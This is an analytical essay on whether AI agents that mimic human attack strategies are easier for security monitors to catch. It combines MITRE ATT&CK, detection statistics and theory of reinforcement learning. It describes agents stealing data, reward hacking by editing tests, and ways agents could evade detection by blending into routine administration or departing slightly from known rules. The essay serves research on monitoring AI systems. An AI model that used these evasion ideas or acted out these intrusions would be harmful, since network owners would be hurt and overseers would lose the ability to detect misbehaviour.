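# Are AI agents that imitate human strategies easier to monitor than agents with strategies of their own?

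## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own. It reads files, runs commands, logs in to services and uses the results to choose its next step. Agents sometimes do harm, either because a criminal directs them to or because their training has gone wrong. The companies that run agents, and the organisations whose networks agents access, therefore use monitors. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that reviews an agent's actions or its written reasoning and flags what looks harmful. How well monitoring works depends partly on what form the misbehaviour takes, and quite often it resembles something a person would do.

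Suppose two AI agents each copy a customer database they had no permission to open. The first steals a password, uses it to log in to a second machine, finds an administrator's password there, and continues from machine to machine until it reaches the database. Human intruders have worked this way for decades. The second gets the same records through operations that appear in no incident report and that nobody would think to connect with theft. Whether a defender would notice each agent is a separate question from whether she would understand what it was doing. The first agent's method is familiar, but its logins look much like those of the administrator whose password it stole. The second agent may set off an alarm because nothing on that network has ever behaved that way, and the analyst who receives the alert may be unable to explain it. Defenders faced these questions in a real case in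 July 2026, after an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The password thief follows a human-like strategy, meaning a course of action that people with the same goal often take. The other agent follows an alien strategy, meaning one that works but is rare or absent in the record of human behaviour.

### What a monitor has to do

"Easier to monitor" combines three separate tasks. A monitor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the behaviour is for, and predict the next step early enough to block it.

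An observer can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. An alert that a server sent ten times its usual traffic at three in the morning shows that something is odd, but very little else. An analyst who already knows that a password thief was in the network can often go back over a month of logs and say what each login was for, even though nobody noticed any of them at the time. A team may know that an agent is after the customer database and still not know what it will do next. Behaviour is legible when an observer can infer the agent's goal from it, so legibility mostly concerns working out the purpose. Monitorability is a broader term for how well a monitor can tell from an agent's reasoning and actions whether it is doing something harmful.

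### The catalogue of human attacks

For computer intrusions, defenders have an unusually good record of what people do. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK. By the account in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project began in 2013 as a way to document how advanced attackers behaved on Windows company networks, so that researchers could test whether their sensors caught it. The catalogue has two main levels. Tactics are the attacker's aims, the "why" of an action; techniques are the means, the "how". Under many techniques sit narrower sub-techniques, and beside them real cases of their use. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part covering company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). (Studies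 from before this spring count 14 tactics, because MITRE split one of them in two in April, as the notes for that release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explain.)

The password thief's behaviour belongs to the tactic MITRE calls Lateral Movement, the techniques attackers use to enter and control remote systems on a network. One of these techniques is Remote Services, in which the intruder uses a valid account to log in to a service that accepts remote connections, then acts as that user. MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) lists real examples, including a group analysts call Ember Bear, which steals credentials inside a victim's network and uses them to move through it.

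A security team turns such an entry into a rule. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Remote Service Logins and Post-Access Activity* (2025) gives one for Linux machines that detects a remote login from a new address, followed by an interactive session or a command that raises the user's privileges, together with an outgoing connection to another machine. The team fills in local details, such as which addresses count as unexpected and which commands count as suspicious. The equivalent Windows rule also lets the team set how much time may pass between the login and the later activity, and list known administrators' machines to exclude.

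The rule needs that list of exceptions because administrators do all of these things too. It is useful because it looks for the combination, and somebody has already worked out what that combination usually means. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) says that analysts often receive alerts with little or no context about the event behind them. A catalogue written from the attacker's perspective lets analysts follow the motive for each action. So when the rule flags the password thief, the analyst also learns the probable purpose of the activity.

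She gets less help predicting the intruder's next step. MITRE points out that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because attackers change their aims as they go. The word "playbook", for the recorded sequence of steps that human attackers usually follow, suggests a fixed order that ATT&CK does not give. Knowing that an intruder is moving between machines narrows down the next step but does not determine it.

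ATT&CK also records only what people have reported, which is less than what they have done. Its editors draw mainly on public accounts of incidents, plus some published research by people who test defences. Strom and colleagues say that victims never publicly report the vast majority of discovered incidents. An agent's step may therefore be missing from the catalogue even though people have long used it. When a study uses ATT&CK to measure human-likeness, a match is fairly good evidence that people take that step, but a failure to match is weak evidence that they don't.

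ATT&CK has also been incomplete in its coverage of AI agents. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that it had found no entry for an AI agent orchestrating a whole attack by itself. MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in October. It also keeps a companion catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020). The name could mislead here, because ATLAS covers adversaries who attack AI systems, for instance by poisoning a model's training data, and not agents that misbehave on their own account. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS is needed because older security models miss the attack paths AI opens up.

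### Known patterns and unusual ones

Rules like the one for remote logins are a form of signature detection, which flags behaviour that matches a known harmful pattern. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from what is normal for that user, machine or network.

The standard descriptions are old but have held up. They are in the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from NIST, the American standards institute. The guide's example of a signature is a filter that looks for an attachment with one particular file name, and misses the same malware once the attacker adds a digit to the name. ATT&CK concentrates on behaviour because a pattern of behaviour is harder to change than a file name. But somebody must still have seen the pattern before. IEEE's *Intrusion Detection* gives the basic limitation of signature detection as its inability to catch attacks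 that are not in its database.

Anomaly detection can catch them, but it also raises false alarms. The software builds a profile of ordinary activity over days or weeks and raises an alert when activity departs far from it. Plenty of harmless work does so too. For example, a big file transfer that happens once a month may not have occurred while the software was building the profile. NIST adds that analysts often struggle to establish why an anomaly alert fired and whether it is real, a drawback that applies directly to alien strategies. In practice, the two methods mix. The remote-login rule matches a known sequence, but it also requires the address to be new, which is a judgement about what is normal.

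### Like a burglar or like an employee

"Human-like" has two senses, and they pull in opposite directions. An agent may resemble human attackers, or it may resemble people doing ordinary work.

An agent that behaves like an attacker should be easier to catch, because the rules describe attackers. Imitating ordinary employees should make it harder to notice, since anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behavior. But the same action can be typical of both groups. Strom and colleagues use the example of a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. It is in ATT&CK because intruders run it to learn where they are, but support staff run it all day to fix connections, so an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. Logging in with a valid account raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. MITRE notes in its description of Lateral Movement that legitimate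 credentials combined with a system's own tools "may be stealthier" than software the intruder brings along.

A finding that agents "behave like humans" tells us little unless we know which humans they behave like. An alien strategy can consist of individually routine actions, combined in a way nobody has used for that purpose, so signature matching and anomaly detection may both miss it.

### Why an agent would resemble people at all

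Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including books, news, code and arguments on web forums. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards the behaviour they want. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely.

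Pre-training gives a model human habits because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what people do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a Claude model that had only been pre-trained. The model was given a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and it continued the story by having him give her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model needed some understanding of ambition and of how an ambitious person treats a rival. According to the paper, a model learns to portray many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

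Bad behaviour would then come from the same repertoire. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about concealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the paperclip-maker is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. They conclude that dangerous behaviour in AI systems should "look familiar to humans", arising from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The familiarity comes from human writing, which includes many fictional machines. An agent of this kind that tried to break into a network would presumably use the methods described in incident reports. Its training data would also include administrators' manuals, so pre-training probably supplies both kinds of resemblance.

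Reinforcement learning has no such tie to people. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right or the task is done, a method no human would think of gets the same reward as a familiar one, and more if it succeeds more often. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the change in terms of optimization pressure, the push that training gives towards whatever scores higher, whether or not anyone intended it. Until recently, nearly all of that pressure came from material that people had written or judged. Training on outcomes removes this link to human writing and judgment. The extreme case is a game-playing program that starts from random settings and reaches superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues accept that any goal-directed behaviour in such a program cannot derive from human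 characters.

A language model after reinforcement learning lies somewhere between the storyteller and the Go program, and the disagreement is about where. Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into many kinds of limb, so the human-like characters should persist as long as they remain a convenient way to get the reward. They also expect that a massive increase in post-training would give new, less human-like kinds of agency more chance to form. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their evidence from that year is only an impression that they had "not intuitively found" their account becoming a worse guide. The impression has some value because they work with these models daily, but it concerns assistants in general rather than agents attacking networks.

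Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests alters the tests and leaves the program broken. It is the clearest example of how loosely reinforcement learning constrains the way an agent earns reward. An unintended strategy can still be a familiar human one, though. Any teacher would recognise this one, because a student who finds the answer key does much the same thing.

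### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before and between their actions. This text is called the chain of thought, and some monitors can check it as well as the actions. Its main reader is usually an automated monitor that flags suspicious passages, after which the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Researchers also read it to learn what a model is trying to do or to discover that a test was faulty. Models that misbehave often state their intentions surprisingly openly. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second example reveals both the purpose and the cause of the action, which a log of the transfer alone would not show.

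This text might be informative for two reasons. On hard problems, current models need to write their reasoning down, because the design of most of them forces any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier problems, they tend to write it down anyway. Neither reason guarantees that a person can follow the text. Its readability comes from pre-training, which leaves models inclined to use words roughly as people do. Understanding a model's chain of thought therefore depends on its resemblance to humans, just as understanding its actions does.

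*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates two requirements: a person must be able to follow the reasoning, and the text must contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result. Several leading models of 2025 did well on both. The paper measures how models reason by default, and notes that a model trying to evade its monitor needs a different kind of test. Korbak and colleagues worry that heavier reinforcement learning will make the text less readable as English. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, look forward to a move away from human language. They wrote in an essay quoted by VentureBeat that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist, using non-human languages".

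A company monitoring its own agent may be able to read the agent's whole chain of thought, but the victim of someone else's agent has only logins, commands and network connections to work from. Good results from reading a model's reasoning are therefore weak evidence of how well a hospital's security team would do against an agent sent by a stranger.

### The two questions

Does an agent's resemblance to people make it easier to monitor now? Will that resemblance last as reinforcement learning takes up more of training?

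The first question needs separate answers for noticing the agent, working out its purpose and anticipating its next step, and each answer may depend on whether the agent resembles an intruder or an employee. The second question is about training, and success in catching today's agents can't settle it. Losing the resemblance to humans would matter little if it helps monitoring only slightly. But if it helps a great deal and is fading, a security team could get excellent results testing its rules against this year's agents and still be badly wrong about next year's.

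## Theory: what resemblance to known attacks gives a monitor

Whether resemblance to people helps a monitor today is partly a statistical question. Suppose a monitor sorts each event in a log into one of a fixed number of kinds. Ordinary staff produce these kinds in proportions that form a probability distribution, B (for benign). The human attackers recorded in ATT&CK and incident reports produce another distribution, H, and the misbehaving agent produces a third, A. A security team can estimate B from its own logs and H from those records, but it can't estimate A until it has seen the agent misbehave.

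A small invented example has only three kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Staff (B) | Human intruders (H) | Alien agent (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 98% | 85% | 85% |
| First-time logins to another machine | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Operations the company seldom uses | 1% | 1% | 14% |

The password thief from the opening example behaves like H. The alien agent logs in to new machines no more often than the staff do, but it performs fourteen times as many rare operations.

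Signature detection depends on how close A is to H, and anomaly detection depends on how far A is from B. In this example, the thief and the alien agent differ from the staff by the same amount, so an anomaly detector would do equally well against both, but a rule written from H would catch the thief and mostly miss the alien agent.

### Four cases

An agent can be near or far from H, and separately near or far from B.

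| | Near ordinary work (B) | Far from ordinary work (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Near known attacks (H) | An intruder logs in with an administrator's stolen password and runs the tools that administrator runs | An intruder tries one stolen password on hundreds of machines in an hour |
| Far from known attacks (H) | An agent assembles the customer database from reports it has permission to run, a few rows at a time | An agent sends the database out through a print server that has never handled customer data |

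Both methods should catch the intruder who tries hundreds of machines. Only anomaly detection is likely to flag the print server. A rule that describes the false administrator will also match the real one. The agent that runs reports is the worst case for a defender, because no rule describes what it does and nothing it does is unusual.

These distances depend on what the log contains. If the company records that someone ran a report but not which rows came back, the agent's log may be identical to an employee's, and then no method can tell them apart. With more detailed records, the same behaviour can be further from B. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre that works with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, has tried to work out the minimum records a defender needs for techniques that look alike in malicious and benign use.

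### How quickly the evidence builds up

If a defender knew both A and B, her best method would be the likelihood-ratio test. She takes each event in the record, divides its probability under A by its probability under B, and multiplies the results:

Λ = A(x₁)/B(x₁) × A(x₂)/B(x₂) × … × A(xₙ)/B(xₙ)

She raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold, which she sets according to how many false alarms she can tolerate. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

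The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how fast the misses become rarer as the record gets longer. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of attacks she misses after n events falls roughly as exp(−n·D(B‖A)). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x)/Q(x) )

D(B‖A) is zero only when A and B are the same. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) proves the lemma and derives the rule of thumb that a defender needs about ln(1/β) / D(B‖A) events to bring the share of missed attacks down to β.

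For the password thief the divergence is 0.113, so by this rule the defender needs about 41 events to miss only 1% of such attacks. If the thief slows down, so that first-time logins make up 2% of its events and routine operations 97%, the divergence drops to 0.003 and the defender needs nearly 1,500 events. The lemma already assumes that she knows the intruder's distribution exactly, so even a defender who knows the playbook needs more events when an attack is closer to ordinary work.

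The simplest form of the lemma assumes that events are independent draws, but the steps in an intrusion are not independent, since one makes the next possible. According to the MIT notes, the result extends to many dependent sequences, provided the defender compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

### What the playbook is worth

In practice the defender does not have A. A signature-style test puts H in its place and scores each event by ln(H/B). Averaged over the agent's behaviour, the score per event is

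D(A‖B) − D(A‖H)

so it rises as the agent moves away from ordinary work and falls as the agent moves away from the playbook. In the example, staff average −0.11 per event, the password thief +0.25 and the alien agent −0.09. On this score the alien agent looks almost exactly like the staff.

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2020), in *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing*, analysed tests of this kind, in which the defender has the wrong distributions. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss rate falls no faster as the record grows than it would with the right distributions, and in bad cases a longer record no longer helps. If the true behaviour is a small divergence R from the modelled behaviour, the worst-case loss in the rate of decline grows with √R, so reducing R a hundredfold reduces the loss only tenfold. This worst case better describes an agent that picks its departures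 from the playbook to avoid the rule than one that departs by accident. Some mismatches cause no loss, because certain toned-down versions of a known attack leave the relative weight of each piece of evidence unchanged and the old rule is still the best one for them.

A defender can also avoid guessing A by using a test that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proposed in the 1960s, which needs only B. The test is pure anomaly detection: she computes the proportions in her record and raises an alarm if their divergence from B is too large. For any attack, the probability of a miss falls as the record grows, at the same exponential rate, D(B‖A), as for a defender who knows the attack in advance. With a long enough record, knowing the playbook barely improves her ability to notice an attack.

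The cost of not having it shows up in shorter records. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, worked out the next term in the formula:

−ln(share missed) ≈ n·D(B‖A) − q·√(n·V)

V measures how much the evidence varies from one benign event to the next. For the likelihood-ratio test, q depends only on the false-alarm rate, and is 3.1 when that rate is 0.1% of benign records. For Hoeffding's test, q also grows with the number of kinds of event. At the same false-alarm rate, it is 3.7 for three kinds, 12.2 for a hundred and 33.8 for a thousand.

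Putting the password thief's numbers into this formula gives the length of record that a defender needs to miss only 1% of attacks:

| Method | Events needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test, attack known | 125 |
| Hoeffding's test, 3 kinds of event | 155 |
| Hoeffding's test, 100 kinds | 970 |
| Hoeffding's test, 1,000 kinds | 6,900 |

(The earlier figure of 41 was lower because the rule of thumb leaves out the second term.) The extra kinds of event here only subdivide the original three and add no information about the attack. A defender who knows the attack can ignore the extra detail, but one who doesn't has to watch every kind of event, and each fluctuates by chance.

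Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence*, describe the same weakness in terms of variance. The variance of Hoeffding's score on benign records grows in proportion to the number of kinds of event, and they consider the test impractical when there are very many. They suggest grouping the events, or looking only for a limited family of anomalies that the defender has some reason to expect. ATT&CK is useful partly because it groups events, reducing a huge variety of raw log entries to a few hundred techniques. But grouping discards whatever distinguishes events in the same group, and an alien strategy might differ from normal work only in those details.

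The problem is much bigger when the order of techniques matters. With 227 techniques there are 51,529 possible ordered pairs, and far more sequences of three or four. A defender who has seen the playbook can look for the few sequences that matter, as in the remote-login rule, while a defender who has only B must learn how often every sequence occurs in innocent work. Intrusions are often short compared with the variety of activity on a network, so the playbook probably helps considerably in practice, despite Hoeffding's result about the long run.

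The agent that quietly runs reports is therefore the worst case for two reasons. Its divergence from the staff is low, so even a perfectly informed defender would need a long record to detect it. Its method is also far from H, so the defender doesn't know what to look for. The false administrator causes only the first difficulty.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are rare, and the value of an alert depends as much on that rarity as on the quality of the detector. Suppose a company logs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A signature rule raises false alarms on 0.1% of benign sessions and catches 80% of human-like attacks but only 10% of alien ones. An anomaly detector raises false alarms on 1% of benign sessions and catches 30% of human-like attacks and 90% of alien ones. These rates are invented. The table shows the results if all 100 harmful sessions are human-like,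 and then if all 100 are alien.

| Detector and type of attack | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule, human-like | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Signature rule, alien | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Anomaly detector, human-like | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| Anomaly detector, alien | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The alien agent takes more work to monitor, even though the anomaly detector catches more alien attacks than the signature rule catches human-like ones. If a person spends ten minutes reading each alert, finding the 80 human-like attacks takes 180 hours, and finding the 90 alien ones takes about 1,680.

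The 90% figure assumes that the alien attack looks unusual. If it looked exactly like ordinary work, the anomaly detector would flag it only 1% of the time, the same rate at which it flags ordinary work.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about real systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore the alarms. He took research on factory and power station operators to suggest that people lose trust in an alarm that is wrong even half the time.

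He then compared this standard with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector in an evaluation for the American military came close to the target. The signature detectors' success rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. This roughly matches the pattern in the invented table, but Axelsson found only one well-founded study of anomaly detection to include, and detectors have changed a great deal since. His arithmetic still applies to any detector with measurable error rates.

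Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), tried to explain why network operators had adopted so few of the many anomaly detectors based on machine learning that researchers had published. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector typically has only normal traffic to learn from. Normal traffic also varies so much that new but harmless activity keeps setting off false alarms, each of which takes up an analyst's time. They also point out that an operator who learns that something is unusual must still work out whether it is an attack. A match with a known attack leaves the operator much less to work out.

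Defenders can reduce the burden of investigating alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which the defender neither acts on every signal nor ignores them all. In terms of Stein's lemma, waiting gives the defender a longer record, but it also gives the intruder more time. Defenders can also investigate only when both detectors fire. If the detectors' false alarms were independent, the company in the example would get about 10 false alerts, alongside 24 true ones for human-like attacks or 9 for alien ones. The share of real alerts would rise to 71% or 47%, but the company would miss most attacks. In reality the false alarms would overlap, since an administrator making emergency repairs at night could easily set off both detectors.

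### Legible and predictable intruders

Besides noticing suspicious behavior, a monitor has to work out its purpose and predict the next step. The clearest formal account of these two tasks comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) contrasts legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal, with predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. If a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, the straight path is the predictable one. A path that swings out to the side is less predictable but more legible, because it shows sooner which cup the arm is reaching for.

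Predictability is a matter of P(actions | goal) and legibility of P(goal | actions). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

An action can therefore be likely given the agent's goal and still reveal nothing about that goal, if it is just as likely given other goals. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that these two properties can conflict.

For example, an intruder might want customer data, a ransom or the directors' email, each equally likely at the start. (These numbers are invented too.) Suppose 60% of intruders steal an administrator's password early on, whatever they are after. The theft is predictable but not legible, because the probability of each goal stays at one third after the analyst sees it. Now suppose the intruder searches for tables of customer names, which 5% of data thieves do at this stage and 0.5% of the others. This search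 is hard to predict, but it is legible, because it raises the probability of data theft to 83%.

The early steps of a human-like intrusion are often compatible with many goals, because many human attackers begin in the same way. The analyst can guess roughly what kind of step comes next without knowing the attacker's goal. She may find it easier to infer the goal of an alien strategy if the agent goes straight for something that only one goal would require.

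Strangeness can help only so far, because Bayes' rule needs some estimate of how likely an action is under each goal, and the analyst has little to base one on when nobody has used the method before. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found a similar limit with robots. Exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal clearer up to a point, but further exaggeration confused observers and made them less confident about the goal. Their observers were novices watching a robot move, so this is only an analogy for a security analyst with logs and several days to study them.

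The robots in these experiments were also designed to make their goals clear. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception, which is closer to an intruder's situation. An agent that wanted to hide its goal would choose steps that fit several goals equally well, and human intrusions typically open with many such steps.

### From "human-like" to "easier to monitor"

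The argument that human-like agents are easier to monitor needs five premises:

1. Misbehaving agents use the strategies that human attackers use.
2. Defenders have recorded those strategies and turned them into rules.
3. Behaviour that matches the rules stands out from ordinary work.
4. An analyst who recognises an attack understands it and can get ahead of it.
5. An alien attack would give the defender less to work with.

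The first premise may not hold, because the catalogue is incomplete. An agent could use entirely human methods and still be far from H, especially if it works like the most skilful intruders, whose methods the catalogue probably covers least well. But an agent learns about intrusions largely from the same kinds of public reports that ATT&CK's editors use, so its methods may well be closer to the catalogue than those of a human expert with unpublished tricks.

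Rules based on known attacks have a different weakness, which is that intruders can study them. Axelsson pointed out that vendors cannot keep the signatures in a commercial product secret, and that cleverer intruders will vary their methods to avoid them. An agent whose training data included ATT&CK starts with much of that knowledge. The √R result suggests that small, well-chosen changes could make a rule much less effective. But the intruder still has to get from one machine to the next and reach the data, which limits how much it can vary its behaviour.

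The third premise faces the best objection. Skilled human intruders already blend into normal administration, which security agencies call living off the land. They use the tools on a system and do not bring in malicious code, as NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) and its partners warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using built-in administration tools to blend in with routine Windows and network activity, which also limited what default logs captured. Joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) also published named Russian as well as Chinese state actors and drew on a recent case in which intruders had kept long-term access to a victim's systems. Even organisations with mature defences find it difficult to tell this activity from legitimate work, according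 to Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques*.

These intruders were human and used catalogued techniques, but their actions fit both H and B. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* (2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable traces are not enough to establish malicious intent. It recommends adding three kinds of context: outside information about the circumstances, the chain of techniques around the event, and details of how the actor carried out the technique. An administrator's login at midnight, for example, is more suspicious if it follows a password reset that nobody requested. Such context makes an attacker's recorded behaviour easier to distinguish from B, but it requires more logging and work. B is itself harder to define when coding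 agents do legitimate work in unusual ways.

The agencies' experience still partly supports the idea that familiarity helps. Once investigators had worked out what the intruders were doing, they could describe it in terms other defenders understood, and those defenders could search their own logs for it.

Recognizing a known attack helps less with anticipating an intruder's actions, because many goals share the same early steps. But a defender who has identified a password thief can reset the stolen password or disconnect the machine without knowing the thief's goal. A rough idea of the next step may be enough for such responses.

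A fair comparison between human-like and alien attacks requires both to be equally far from ordinary work. A defender who knows the human playbook then has an advantage against the human-like attack, and that advantage is large when the intrusion is short and the log contains many kinds of event. The advantage can disappear if the human-like attack is closer to ordinary work than the alien one. Alien attacks can be very conspicuous, much as moves no person would find can give away a chess player who is consulting a computer. An agent that sends a database through a print server, for example, may be far easier to notice than one that imitates an administrator perfectly.

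## Theory: when training moves an agent away from human strategies

Knowing human strategies helps a defender only while agents use them. How long agents keep using them depends on what reinforcement learning rewards and on whether the agents ever try anything else.

### The penalised objective

Developers usually want a model to earn more reward without straying too far from the model they started with. The standard objective combines the two aims, and training maximises

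expected reward − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured the distance between an intruder and ordinary staff. β sets the price of moving away. (It has nothing to do with the miss rate β in the earlier rule of thumb.) Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the exact solution:

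π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Here y is anything the model might do, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of y is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose an agent in training has two ways to reach a customer database. It begins by using the password thief's strategy 99.9% of the time and an alien strategy 0.1% of the time, and the alien one earns 0.5 more reward. (These numbers are invented.)

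| β | Reward advantage of the alien strategy | Alien share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.7, because a monitor's flag costs the known strategy 0.2 | 52% |

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the alien strategy by exp(5), or about 148. Halving β squares that factor, to about 22,000. The two strategies are equally likely when β is about 0.072, so a modest reduction in β can produce an agent that hardly ever follows the human playbook instead of one that usually does. If both strategies earned the same reward, training would not change their ratio, and the agent would still behave like a human intruder 99.9% of the time.

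Real training does not always include the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training models that reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point anyway. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, every mixture of fully successful strategies scores the same, so the objective does not favour the human one. Keeping the penalty but making β very small should in theory preserve the original ratios among successful strategies, but he argues that in practice a model that can't match the ideal solution exactly tends to collapse onto a few successful outputs. A collapsed agent might be easy to catch once someone has seen what it does, because it keeps doing the same thing.

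The penalty may also be too weak to matter when the reward is faulty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the outcome departs further from the ideal as errors in the reward grow and the penalty shrinks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained against a flawed AI judge learned to game it in much the same way at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. The two results are compatible if the reward for gaming the judge was large enough to outweigh even the heaviest of those penalties.

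The training method itself seems partly responsible for keeping a model close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on supplied examples, in both language models and robot-control models. Of the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tended to reach those closest to the original model, while training on examples could end up arbitrarily far from it.

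### Strategies that training never tries

The formula assumes that training finds the best solution. At β = 0.01, it would give the alien strategy almost all the probability even if that strategy had started with a probability of one in a trillion. But a model can learn only from attempts it makes, and in a run of 100,000 attempts, the chance of trying such a strategy even once is one in ten million.

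Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved a formal version of this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their coverage coefficient is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. Better exploration can reduce the number of answers that need grading, but it can't reduce computing time below the smaller of the coverage coefficient and a quantity that depends on the reward and β. The result holds for any algorithm in their framework, which describes a simplified kind of model.

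Experiments are consistent with the theorem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. The model learned nothing with any of them, including two that were designed to give credit for individual steps and that ran for about five times as long. All four methods succeeded on an easier version, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

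*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used a small artificial world to find how rare an action can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it, a threshold that lies between a probability of a fifth and a trillionth. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures the better bet is to switch. The researchers controlled how rare this better action was by changing how often the games showed a timely switch. They then used reinforcement learning without a penalty, in runs of 102,400 attempts.

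When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training made the rare action even rarer, cutting its probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning reward. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the new action won at least once. A run had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35. If that figure carried over, a strategy that started with a probability of one in a trillion and always worked would need about 35 trillion attempts. The models were tiny, however, and according to the paper, the threshold is specific to its puzzle and training recipe.

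Two other findings matter more for monitoring. First, near the threshold, a run almost always learned the switch for all nine types of obstacle or for none, and two runs with identical settings could get opposite results. A security team that tests its rules against one trained agent may therefore learn little about another agent trained the same way. Second, a skill could spread to cases where the model had never used it. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points because switching had worked on other types. A general habit can therefore make an agent likely to do something it has never tried. For example, an agent rewarded in programming exercises for unusual uses of ordinary tools might carry that habit into a network.

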